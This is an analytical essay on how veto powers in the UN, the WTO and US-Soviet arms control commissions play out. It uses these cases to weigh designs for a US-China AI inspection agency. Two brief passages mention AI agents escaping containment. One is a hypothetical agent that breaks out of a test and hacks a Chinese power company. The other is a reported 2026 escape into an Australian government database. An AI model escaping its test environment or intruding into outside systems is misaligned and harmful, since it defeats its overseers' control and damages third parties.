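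Boutros-Ghali's defeat also showed his successors that a Secretary-General who wants a second term has to satisfy five governments throughout the first. The head of an AI agency whose reappointment could be vetoed in the same way might hesitate to approve an inspection in California or Shenzhen in the last year of a term, even if neither the United States nor China could veto the inspection itself.

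### The contest of 2026

António Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026. The Security Council held its first straw poll on his successor on 30 July. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, reportedly won the most votes (Massoud, 2026, *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll*).

The sixth poll, on 16 October, was the first with red ballots. Grynspan had nine "encourage" votes, but she and the next two candidates each had two permanent members against them, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). After the ninth poll, on 20 November, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, urged candidates without enough support to "step aside", according to Massoud's *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (2026).

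The table shows the leading candidates' results in the tenth poll, on 30 November. The figures come from ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Nusseibeh gains ground but UN chief race remains deadlocked* (2026), which differ on one figure.

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
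| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 or 7 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan had gained two supporters in six weeks but was no closer to the job, because the same number of permanent members opposed her. Nusseibeh had made more progress. The number of permanent members against her had fallen from three to one in ten days, but she still needed that member's consent and a ninth vote. Human rights groups oppose her because her country is accused of backing a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war, which it denies.

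The ballots don't show which permanent members are blocking which candidates. American officials said in October that none of the candidates was ideal, but they had not ruled out supporting one. In early December, *Come January, Will the UN Remain Virtually Headless?* (Deen, 2026) reported that ten polls had still not produced a choice.

The delay was still shorter than in 1971, when the Council settled on Waldheim on 21 December, ten days before the post fell vacant. But no Secretary-General has finished a term without a successor in place, and the Charter has no rule for what happens if one does.

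According to The Straits Times, 1 for 8 Billion, a group that campaigns for a more open selection process, gave a briefing on what could happen next. The possibilities ranged from the Council naming an acting head to the Assembly extending a term by itself, as it did for Lie. Guterres has refused to stay on as a caretaker. Some diplomats have suggested that one of his under-secretaries-general could take over while the Council keeps looking.

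Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, expects that the Security Council and the General Assembly could keep meeting for at least a time without a Secretary-General, but that nobody could make senior appointments or handle the budget. An AI agency without a head might similarly continue routine inspections for some months, then struggle to hire inspectors or pay for new equipment.

### Rulings that no single government can block

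Under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a ruling took effect only if every government accepted it, so the loser could block it. The WTO's founders knew how much damage this veto could do. When the WTO opened in 1995, it switched to negative consensus, which means a ruling is adopted unless every government rejects it. Since the winner has no reason to reject the ruling, adoption is practically automatic.

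Governments that were giving up their veto over rulings wanted protection against badly reasoned ones, so they created the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges, to hear appeals. Three of the seven decide each case. Each judge serves a four-year term, renewable once.

The founders did not extend negative consensus to the choice of judges.

| Step in a trade dispute | Rule | Can one member block it? |
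|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel to hear a complaint | Negative consensus, from the second request | Only the first request |
| Adopting the panel's ruling | Negative consensus, but only after any appeal has ended | No, if nobody appeals |
| Adopting the appeal judges' ruling | Negative consensus | No |
| Authorising retaliation against a member that disobeys | Negative consensus | No |
| Appointing an appeal judge | Consensus | Yes |

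The rules differ for a practical reason. Negative consensus suits a ruling because members have a single text to accept or reject. If they used it for nominations, India and Brazil could each nominate a judge for the same seat, each would block a consensus against its own candidate, and both candidates would be appointed. An independent committee could avoid this by proposing one person for each seat. The WTO does have a committee that recommends candidates, but members must still approve its choice by consensus.

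The rule on appeals then turns a shortage of judges into a veto. If the losing government appeals, members cannot adopt the panel's ruling until the appeal ends. With no judges to hear it, this "appeal into the void", as trade lawyers call it, never ends, and the loser doesn't have to comply.

### How the United States emptied the court

Barack Obama's administration blocked the reappointment of some judges but let others take their places, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. Those blocked included Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, whom the administration opposed in 2016 because of rulings he had helped to write. From 2017, Donald Trump's first administration refused to let anyone fill a vacancy. As terms expired, the Appellate Body shrank from seven judges to three. Two more terms then ended, and from 11 December 2019 it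 lacked the three judges it needed to hear a case. The last judge left in November 2020. Joe Biden's administration also blocked appointments.

The basic American complaint is that the judges made law. The US Trade Representative's office, USTR, argued in February 2020 that there was no legitimacy in submitting to a rule "imposed by three individuals sitting in Geneva" without Congress's approval. METI, Japan's trade ministry, lists five more specific objections that the United States has raised:

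- The judges ignored a 90-day limit for deciding appeals.
- Some went on hearing cases after their terms had ended.
- They gave opinions on issues that they did not need to decide.
- They reviewed the meaning of members' domestic laws.
- They treated their own rulings as precedents.

Some of these complaints were accurate. The judges often missed the 90-day limit in later years, and they did finish cases after leaving office. Their defenders reply that appeals had grown longer and more complicated, and that the court had openly let departing judges complete their cases since the 1990s. The WTO's rules also require the judges to address every issue raised in an appeal, even where the treaty is vague, so they can't avoid interpreting it.

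In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted principles that would have met much of the American criticism. Under them, the judges would have kept to the 90-day limit unless the parties agreed to extend it, and would not have treated past rulings as binding. The United States rejected the draft because it did not explain why the judges had felt free to depart from the existing rules.

The other members mainly argue that, whatever the merits of the complaints, a government has no right to keep the court shut while it seeks reform, because the treaty requires members to fill vacancies as they arise. Colombia repeated this argument on behalf of 132 members on 24 November 2026, when it proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start choosing judges, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

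The United States refused again, saying it had identified 56 examples of the judges exceeding their powers between 2000 and 2019. Seven months earlier, in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), it had argued that the proposal would restore the conditions that caused the problem, and that talks would be unproductive until members considered whether reform was possible.

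The WTO's founding agreement allows voting when members can't reach consensus, and some lawyers have proposed filling the vacancies that way. But the rules on disputes specifically require consensus for these appointments. Members have never tried to outvote the United States on this, probably because they would rather keep it in a damaged WTO than repair the WTO without it.

Protecting the rulings may have given governments more reason to block the judges' appointments. A government that disliked a ruling could not block it, and changing the underlying rules also required consensus, so opposing appointments was the only step it could take alone.

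### What happened to the appeals

Appeals in 25 disputes were pending at the end of 2022, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), and governments have since filed more. The United States left the court without judges, but any member that loses a case can take advantage of this by appealing. The European Union complained in the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026) that Indonesia had appealed a ruling on its raw materials even though the EU had offered to arbitrate. In November 2025 the EU and Indonesia both appealed parts of a ruling on stainless steel.

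In February 2026, the United States used the vacancy on the WTO's Appellate Body to protect itself. A panel had upheld a Chinese complaint about tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, an American climate and energy law, and the United States appealed. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the appeal came up for discussion on the same day the United States blocked new judges for the 95th time. China won before the panel, but it has no final ruling to enforce because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

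The rest of the system still works. Members started 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). A complaint can put pressure on a government even if the ruling never becomes final, and some losers choose not to appeal. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* discusses two such cases, one on European steel and one on Costa Rican avocados, in which the parties had already agreed to arbitrate any appeal.

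In 2020 the EU, China and other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on a clause that lets two governments settle a trade dispute by arbitration if both agree, so other WTO members do not have to consent. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, hear each appeal. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought it to 62 WTO members, which account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Its members include Japan and Britain but not the United States.

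The participants choose their pool of arbitrators by consensus, the same rule that failed in the Appellate Body. Consensus has worked so far because governments that didn't want binding appeals had no reason to join. The United States is among those that stayed out, so the arrangement can't help China enforce its victory over the American tax credits.

*The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (Sumana and Van den Bossche, 2025) predicts that the Appellate Body will remain out of action for years. Van den Bossche served on the Appellate Body until 2017, so he has a personal interest in its reputation, but the American position gives little reason to doubt the forecast.

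The MPIA is a more promising model for trade than for AI. Sixty-two governments can gain from enforcing trade rules among themselves, but if they appointed AI inspectors to get around an American block on appointments, those inspectors would still need the US government's permission to enter an American laboratory.

### Keeping an AI agency's posts filled

An AI treaty could keep the outgoing head in office until a successor arrives, which is called a holdover. This favours whichever government likes the incumbent. If the United States were happy with the head, it could veto every successor and extend a four-year term indefinitely. Limiting the holdover to six months would reduce the temptation. The treaty itself should grant the extension, because the United States objected when the WTO's judges allowed it under their own procedures. The incumbent may also refuse to stay, as Guterres has,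 or die in office, as Hammarskjöld did.

The agency would therefore also need a deputy who takes over automatically. Members could elect the deputy in the same vote as the head, before anyone knew who would benefit from a vacancy. If the deputy turned out to be sympathetic to China, Beijing would still have a reason to prolong the search for a new head. Electing two or three deputies and drawing lots among them would make a vacancy harder to exploit. The acting head must have full power to order inspections, hire staff and spend money. Otherwise a government could weaken the agency by keeping the top job empty.

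A third safeguard is a majority vote after a deadline. Suppose the Security Council had to choose by consensus of the permanent members until 30 November, and after that by ten votes out of 15. If members voted as they did in the tenth poll, Grynspan would win with 11 votes. But a government that expected to win the later vote would have no reason to compromise before the deadline, so its opponent's veto could only delay the result. The United States and China would foresee this when they negotiated the treaty, and might treat the majority vote as the real rule.

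They might still accept it, since both already belong to inspection bodies whose heads they cannot veto. The IAEA's board chooses its director general by a two-thirds majority. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, who had questioned its claims about Iraqi weapons, but dropped its opposition after finding too little support. Great powers can influence such posts in other ways. In 2002 the United States threatened to withhold its contributions and persuaded the Chemical Weapons Convention's members to dismiss their director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions.

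If the United States and China insisted on a veto over the agency's head, the treaty could limit how many candidates each could reject. An independent committee might nominate five people, and each government could strike two. At least one name would always remain, and the council could choose by majority if there were more. Arbitration bodies already use such lists to pick arbitrators. If a third government also had two strikes, the list would need seven names. The governments would then mainly disagree over who sat on the committee, though the treaty could settle that before anyone knew the candidates.

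For posts held by several people, such as judges or senior inspectors, the agency could elect a reserve for each seat, who would take over automatically when it fell vacant. If the reserve's full term began only then, one round of elections would fill each seat for two terms. The WTO's court lost its quorum about two and a half years after the United States began blocking all new judges. Reserves would have given members several more years to negotiate, though a patient enough government could still have waited for the reserves to leave office.

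All the posts should carry a single, non-renewable term, perhaps of six or seven years. If reappointment had not been possible, Washington could not have denied it to Boutros-Ghali or Chang, and their colleagues would have had less reason to worry about offending Washington.

The safeguard most likely to change a government's behaviour is one that removes any benefit it gets from a vacancy. The WTO could have made a panel's ruling final if no judges were available to hear an appeal within, say, 90 days. The United States would then have gained nothing in the tax-credit case by keeping the court empty. WTO members discussed making panel rulings final at an information session in October 2026.

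An AI treaty could apply the same idea to challenge inspections by sending inspectors in if no head or deputy has checked the request within 12 hours. A few poorly justified requests might get through, but the council could still stop them by a three-quarters vote. A government that wanted to keep inspectors out would then have more reason to want a competent head than a vacancy.

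## Bodies of two states in which each can block

Most safeguards against a veto rely on other members to outvote the state that holds it, rule on its claims or take over a post it keeps empty. These safeguards do not work in a two-key body, which has only two member states and can act only when both agree. The American and Chinese council in the MIRI draft is one example.

The United States set up several such bodies with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to oversee their nuclear arms treaties. The table covers four of them, none of which had a judge or a casting vote.

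| Commission | Treaty | Who could call a meeting | What the two sides could settle there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (1972) | The ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, and a freeze on missile launchers | Either side, with at least two sessions a year | Questions about compliance, procedures for dismantling weapons, proposals for amendments |
| Special Verification Commission (1987) | The INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Either side, with no regular sessions | Questions about compliance, measures to make the treaty work better |
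| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (1991) | START, which cut long-range nuclear forces | Either side | The same, and how the treaty applied to new kinds of weapon |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission (2010) | New START, which replaced START | Either side, with at least two sessions a year | The same, and technical changes that left each side's main rights alone |

If the two sides failed to agree, the treaty stayed in force as written and each government kept its own interpretation. A dissatisfied government could complain in public, retaliate or withdraw.

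The INF Treaty gave each side the right to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and New START gave each side 18 a year. These inspections did not need a commission's approval, so neither government could use its veto there to keep inspectors out. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the accused government can block any challenge inspection in the council.

### Problems the commissions solved

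In 1974 the US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission agreed on how each side would dismantle old missile launchers so that the other could see they were gone. Two years later the Soviet Union admitted that it had fallen behind schedule on 41 of them. The two sides set a new deadline of 1 June 1976, and the Soviet Union agreed not to send more new missile submarines on sea trials until it had finished.

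The Soviet Union also complained about large shelters that the United States had put over missile silos it was rebuilding, because Soviet satellites could not see underneath. American officials said the shelters kept out the weather, but in 1977 the United States reduced their size by about half.

In another case, American intelligence noticed the Soviet Union using an air-defence radar during missile tests, which might have meant it was adapting the radar for missile defence. The United States raised this in 1975 and the activity soon stopped, though the Soviet Union never accepted that it had broken the treaty. In 1978 the commission agreed on what counted as a forbidden test.

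Neither government had to admit wrongdoing in these cases, and the commission's rules kept its discussions private unless both sides agreed to publish them. Changing a shelter or switching off a radar was also a small concession compared with losing the treaty.

The later commissions did similar work. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined the START commission, so five governments had to agree. They still produced dozens of agreements, mostly on inspection procedures. New START's commission decided each year how many missile tests the two countries would share flight data on.

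An agreement reached in a commission could still fail at home. In 1997, after four years of work, negotiators in the Standing Consultative Commission agreed on how to distinguish permitted from forbidden missile defences. Bill Clinton never sent the agreement to the Senate, and it never took effect.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile

The commissions did much worse when one side had deliberately built something illegal. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help guide a missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 750 km from the nearest border and facing across Siberia.

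The United States took this to the Standing Consultative Commission, where the Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking spacecraft. Neither side could make the commission rule on it. The Soviet Union let American congressmen visit the site in 1987 but kept denying the breach. The United States said it would not conclude a START treaty until the radar came down. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle it. American pressure and Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations probably did more to settle the case than six years of talks in the commission.

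The INF Treaty collapsed over a compliance dispute. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Either government could have convened the Special Verification Commission at once, but the commission did not meet until November 2016, its first session in 13 years. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of its own breaches, including deploying missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

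The United States could not easily prove its case without revealing how it had gathered the evidence. According to American intelligence, Russia had tested the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed the longer tests from fixed launchers for some types of missile, so each test could look legal by itself. Russia said the missile's range was 480 km and displayed its canister, but the canister could not settle what the range was. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

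### The end of New START

Either party to New START could call a meeting of the treaty's commission, but the other could block it by not attending. The commission last met in October 2021. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. The two sides arranged a session in Cairo that November to discuss this, but Russia called it off the day before it was due to start. The United States then declared Russia in breach, partly for failing to meet.

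Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, though he said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for another year after the treaty ended. Russia and the United States had not formally agreed on this when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its commission had last met more than four years earlier.

During the suspension, the United States could still count Russian silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but without inspectors it could not be sure how many warheads each missile carried. American officials concluded that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024, though they could not say so with confidence.

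### Why the commissions could do without a judge

Satellite monitoring served much of the purpose that a vote or a court would serve in a larger organisation. The negotiators of 1972 limited launchers instead of missiles largely because each side could count launchers by satellite, as silos took a long time to build and stayed in place. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them, so each could find out most of what it wanted to know without the other's consent.

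Either state could also leave, with six months' notice under the ABM and INF treaties and three months' notice under New START. A state that still wanted the treaty therefore had a reason to take the other's complaints seriously. The right to leave also limited the damage from being deceived. The United States and the Soviet Union each had enough well-protected warheads to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so a few dozen hidden missiles would not have decided a war. A government that discovered them could leave the treaty and build more missiles of its own.

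Inspections became more important as treaties began to cover things that were hard to see by satellite, such as mobile missiles and the number of warheads inside a nose cone. The two governments wrote the right to inspect into the treaties because neither would have wanted to ask for permission each time.

### What each country can see of the other's AI

Satellites can find a large data centre. It takes months to build, needs as much electricity as a city and gives off a lot of heat, so a site for the biggest training runs would be hard to hide. Smaller sites would be easier to hide, and a group of them might train a model together.

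A data centre's use is far harder to observe than its existence, because satellites can't show what its chips are doing or who is using them. Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An American satellite image of a data centre in the Gulf would not show that one of its tenants was Chinese. A finished model is even harder to track, because it fits on a few hard drives.

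Spies and hackers could fill some of these gaps, but a hacker with enough access to a laboratory to check its training code could usually steal the code too. Washington and Beijing could promise to tolerate each other's satellites, which only observe missile silos, but it is hard to imagine either making the same promise about hackers.

An AI body in which either state could block decisions would therefore depend much more on inspectors than the 1972 commission did. The treaty would have to give each country a fixed number of inspection visits, as the INF Treaty did, and leave the new body to work out what inspectors could measure.

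A country could still leave the treaty if its rival cheated, but it might do so too late. The risk depends on how long an advantage in AI lasts. If the cheating country got six months ahead and its rival could catch up in a year, the threat to leave would work roughly as it did with missiles. If the cheating country could use those six months to build systems that improved themselves faster than any rival could follow, its rival would be free to compete again but unable to catch up. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and a cautious government would plan for the second.

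Retaliation may also be getting weaker. The United States could respond to a Chinese breach by refusing to sell China any advanced chips, but Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told reporters in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could still buy under licence. He thought this was because China was trying to develop its own chips, though he said it was "many years behind".

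### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

The AI arrangements that Washington and Beijing have agreed on are much weaker than the Cold War commissions. American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before Joe Biden left office. After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, China announced a new dialogue without a date, and the United States at first made no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

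Both governments confirmed the dialogue at the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) contains the American statement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both that statement and the one from China's State Council.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
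| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". The two texts are otherwise nearly identical and very modest. Because the dialogue is only for exchanging views, it makes no decisions that either country could veto. Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too (The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

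The channel could still prevent a serious mistake. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning from Washington, with details that Chinese engineers could check, would make that less likely. The United States originally proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but the published text doesn't define an incident.

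By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what either should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a technical accident could still look like an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union were much more exact in 1988, when they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile test, including the planned date and the launch and impact areas.

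The channel also cannot make anyone send a warning, believe one or answer a call. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who refused to speak to him. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, which suggests that both see the problem.

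### Whether the November round took place

There is no public sign that officials held a separate round in November. On 8 October Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, would not give a date and referred the question to another department. On 10 November Bessent said Trump and Xi's upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

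The presidents met on 19 November and discussed AI. According to China's official account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer communication about AI's security risks, and Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence. The account mentions neither a round of the dialogue nor any progress on the channel. The two governments might count the summit itself as the promised exchange, though the presidents probably did not compare testing methods.

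Bessent gave a different account the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, AsiaOne reported. In the Chinese account, Xi said only that AI should always remain under human control. Even if both governments meant the same thing, neither could check the other's compliance, because satellites cannot show whether an officer or a computer chose a target. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

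### Starting with two states

The best argument for starting with the United States and China is that starting with two powers has worked before. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. This helped governments finish the Chemical Weapons Convention two years later, and both the United States and Russia joined, although its executive council can outvote either of them. A body in which the United States and China each hold a veto may therefore be a step towards one without vetoes.

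Two governments can also agree faster than fifty, and they can test an inspection method on each other before asking other countries to accept it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members, is a more mixed precedent. Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts in 1967, and the other negotiators then had to improve a text the two superpowers had already agreed on. The changes they won included a promise of negotiations on nuclear disarmament, which many still complain the nuclear powers have not kept. India considered the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign it, and later built a bomb.

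States outside a bilateral deal can also undermine it. The INF Treaty left China free to build the missiles that the United States and Russia had given up, and in 2019 the Trump administration cited China's large arsenal of them as another reason to leave. A joint US-Chinese limit on AI training would face the same objection if a company in France or the Gulf caught up. The two governments could punish such a company more easily than they could punish each other, but other countries would have little reason to help enforce a limit they had no part in setting.

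Third countries may also be the victims. One of the AI agents that escaped in 2026 got into an Australian government database, and Australia would not have received a warning sent over a line between the United States and China. Allies can sometimes protect themselves by lobbying a member. When the Soviet Union wanted to keep some of its medium-range missiles in Asia, Japan objected, and the final INF Treaty banned them everywhere. Countries without a close ally among the members would have less chance of this. They would at least need copies of any alert that affected them.

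When a reporter asked whether China's dialogue with the United States was a sufficient framework for governing AI, China's foreign ministry replied that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). After the United States signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries in November, Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive circles. But China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had already suggested that Beijing and Washington jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Smaller countries might reasonably ask how many of those rules would be settled before the UN discussed them.

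The two governments also want different outcomes from the dialogue. China presents it as part of a wider system, while Trump used the Shenzhen summit to repeat his opposition to global regulation, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. In a body of two, Washington can stop the dialogue from growing into anything larger by refusing to agree.

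## Why vetoes are hard to take back, and clauses that could end them

The Security Council's history gives little reason to expect the United States and China to give up vetoes in an AI agency, even if they accepted them on the understanding that they would do so once they trusted the other members. None of the Council's five permanent members has given up its veto since 1945, and the UN Charter lets each of them block any amendment that would take it away.

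### The lock in the Charter

Article 108 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, requires two-thirds of the General Assembly to vote for an amendment. Two-thirds of UN members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. With 193 members, that means 129 votes and 129 ratifications. The amendment then binds every member, including those that opposed it. Brazil or Japan cannot block an amendment alone, but France, a permanent member, can do so by refusing to ratify it.

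Article 109 offers another route, a general conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one, so no permanent member can veto the conference itself. But its recommendations need the same ratifications as any other amendment.

A permanent member can defeat an amendment by not ratifying it, which leaves no recorded veto for the Assembly to debate. Ratification also depends on domestic politics. An American president who wanted to give up the US veto would need the consent of 67 senators, so 34 could block the change.

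The Security Council's permanent members can block limits on the veto as well as its abolition. India's delegate pointed out in April 2026 that effective limits would need a Charter amendment, which is "again subject to a veto", according to the United Nations' *Intergovernmental negotiations on the question of equitable representation*.

### The enlargement of 1965

Governments have changed the Council's membership and voting rules only once. By 1963 decolonisation had more than doubled the UN's original membership of 51, and the new states wanted more seats. On 17 December the Assembly voted 97 to 11, with four abstentions, to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15. Of the permanent members, only the Nationalist government in Taiwan voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained.

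All five nevertheless ratified the amendment, which took effect on 31 August 1965. They probably did not want to offend dozens of new states whose support both sides in the Cold War were seeking. A permanent member's opposition is therefore not always final, but the five gave up little in this case, because the amendment added four elected members and did not change the veto.

India argues that the enlargement helped the veto holders, because the number of elected members rose from six to ten while the number of veto holders stayed at five. Each elected member lost a little power on the Shapley–Shubik index, but so did the veto holders as a group.

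### Plans that never reached a vote

The General Assembly has been discussing a further enlargement of the Security Council since 1993. In March 1997 its president, Razali Ismail of Malaysia, proposed adding five permanent members without vetoes and four elected members. His plan would also have urged the existing permanent members to use their vetoes only against enforcement measures, and scheduled a review after ten years. Italy and Pakistan, whose rivals Germany and India hoped for permanent seats, helped organise the opposition. In 1998 the Assembly decided that any resolution on enlargement would need the support of two-thirds of all UN members, and Razali's plan never came to a vote.

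Three rival drafts followed in 2005.

| Plan | Total members | New permanent seats | Vetoes for new permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razali, 1997 | 24 | 5 | None |
| Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, 2005 | 25 | 6 | None until a review after 15 years |
| African Union, 2005 | 26 | 6 | Yes, immediately |
| Uniting for Consensus, 2005 | 25 | None | No new permanent members |

Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the G4, needed African votes to reach a two-thirds majority. But in August 2005 African leaders refused to give up their demand for immediate vetoes. That month China's ambassador said he and his American counterpart had agreed to work against the G4 plan. None of the 2005 drafts reached a vote either.

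Formal negotiations began in 2009, and the Assembly has renewed them every year. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, governments promised to intensify efforts to agree on the future of the veto, including limits on its scope and use. That November, negotiators held their first discussion devoted to limiting it. The United Nations' *Revised Co-Chairs' Elements Paper on Convergences and Divergences* (2025) lists the main ideas: letting a large majority of the Assembly overrule a veto, restricting vetoes to enforcement, or requiring more than one permanent member to vote no to block a resolution.

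Requiring two vetoes to block a decision would work badly in an AI agency where only the United States and China have vetoes. Each would need the other's agreement to block anything, so neither would be protected against the other.

### What each bloc wants

The negotiators spent a day on the veto in April 2026. The table gives the positions of the main blocs.

| Bloc | Position on the veto |
|---|---|
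| G4 | New permanent members should have it in principle, but not use it before a review after 15 years |
| African Group | Abolish it, or give it to new permanent members immediately |
| L.69, a group of developing countries, and the Caribbean Community | The same as the African Group |
| Arab Group | If it remains, new permanent members should have it, including an Arab state |
| Uniting for Consensus, which includes Italy, Pakistan, Mexico and South Korea | Abolish it eventually, restrict it now, and create no new vetoes or permanent seats |
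| Nordic countries | Reform should lead to fewer vetoes, though they support new permanent seats |
| Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg | Limit its use, and be very careful about extending it |

The African position opposes the veto but asks for more of them, which can look contradictory. Its supporters answer that permanent members without vetoes would be second-class, and that Africa, which has no permanent seat, would have exchanged one kind of inequality for another. Pakistan replied that "the problem cannot be the solution". It would prefer a 26-member council with more elected members, where a resolution would need at least 16 votes. A permanent member could still block a resolution, but would have to defy more governments to do so.

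Among the permanent members, Russia called forced limits unrealistic, and China described the veto as a safety valve. France thought candidates for permanent seats could legitimately ask for a veto, but its own proposal to restrain veto use is voluntary and involves no amendment. Britain called for the veto to be used responsibly. The Biden administration had said in September 2024 that it supported two permanent African seats without vetoes.

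The negotiations ended their 2026 session without an agreed text, and on 28 July the Assembly postponed them to the next session. IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) blames the 13 members of Uniting for Consensus, which insist on broad agreement before anyone drafts a text. IANS is an Indian news agency, and India is a party to the dispute. According to the 2025 elements paper, the African and Arab groups also wanted to agree on a model before negotiating over a text.

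India's ambassador complained in October that governments had turned the search for consensus on Security Council reform into a "disguised, de facto veto", according to IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026). The General Assembly's original 2008 decision asked only for the "widest possible political acceptance". But China still insists on consensus, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026).

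The reform might have failed even if it had gone to a vote. In the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), a transcript of the July meeting, the G4 counted 119 states that had supported both new permanent and new elected seats that session. That is a majority, but ten short of two-thirds, and those states disagree about vetoes for the new members.

Article 108 requires every permanent member to ratify a Charter amendment. This explains why other members cannot abolish the veto, but it only partly explains why the Council has not grown since 1965. Recent plans to enlarge it failed among the ordinary members, before any permanent member had to decide whether to ratify. The permanent members may still have contributed to these failures, since other governments have less reason to make painful compromises over an amendment that Washington, Beijing or Moscow might not ratify.

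The two ambassadors who chaired the 2026 talks suggested a new idea, "fixed regional seats", whose occupants could stand for re-election either a set number of times or indefinitely. India objected that the plan would give veto power to unidentified states. The G4 also complained that no government had proposed it, though China praised it as innovative. The plan would at least stop vetoes from being permanent, because a state that lost an election would lose its veto too.

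### Two vetoes that changed hands

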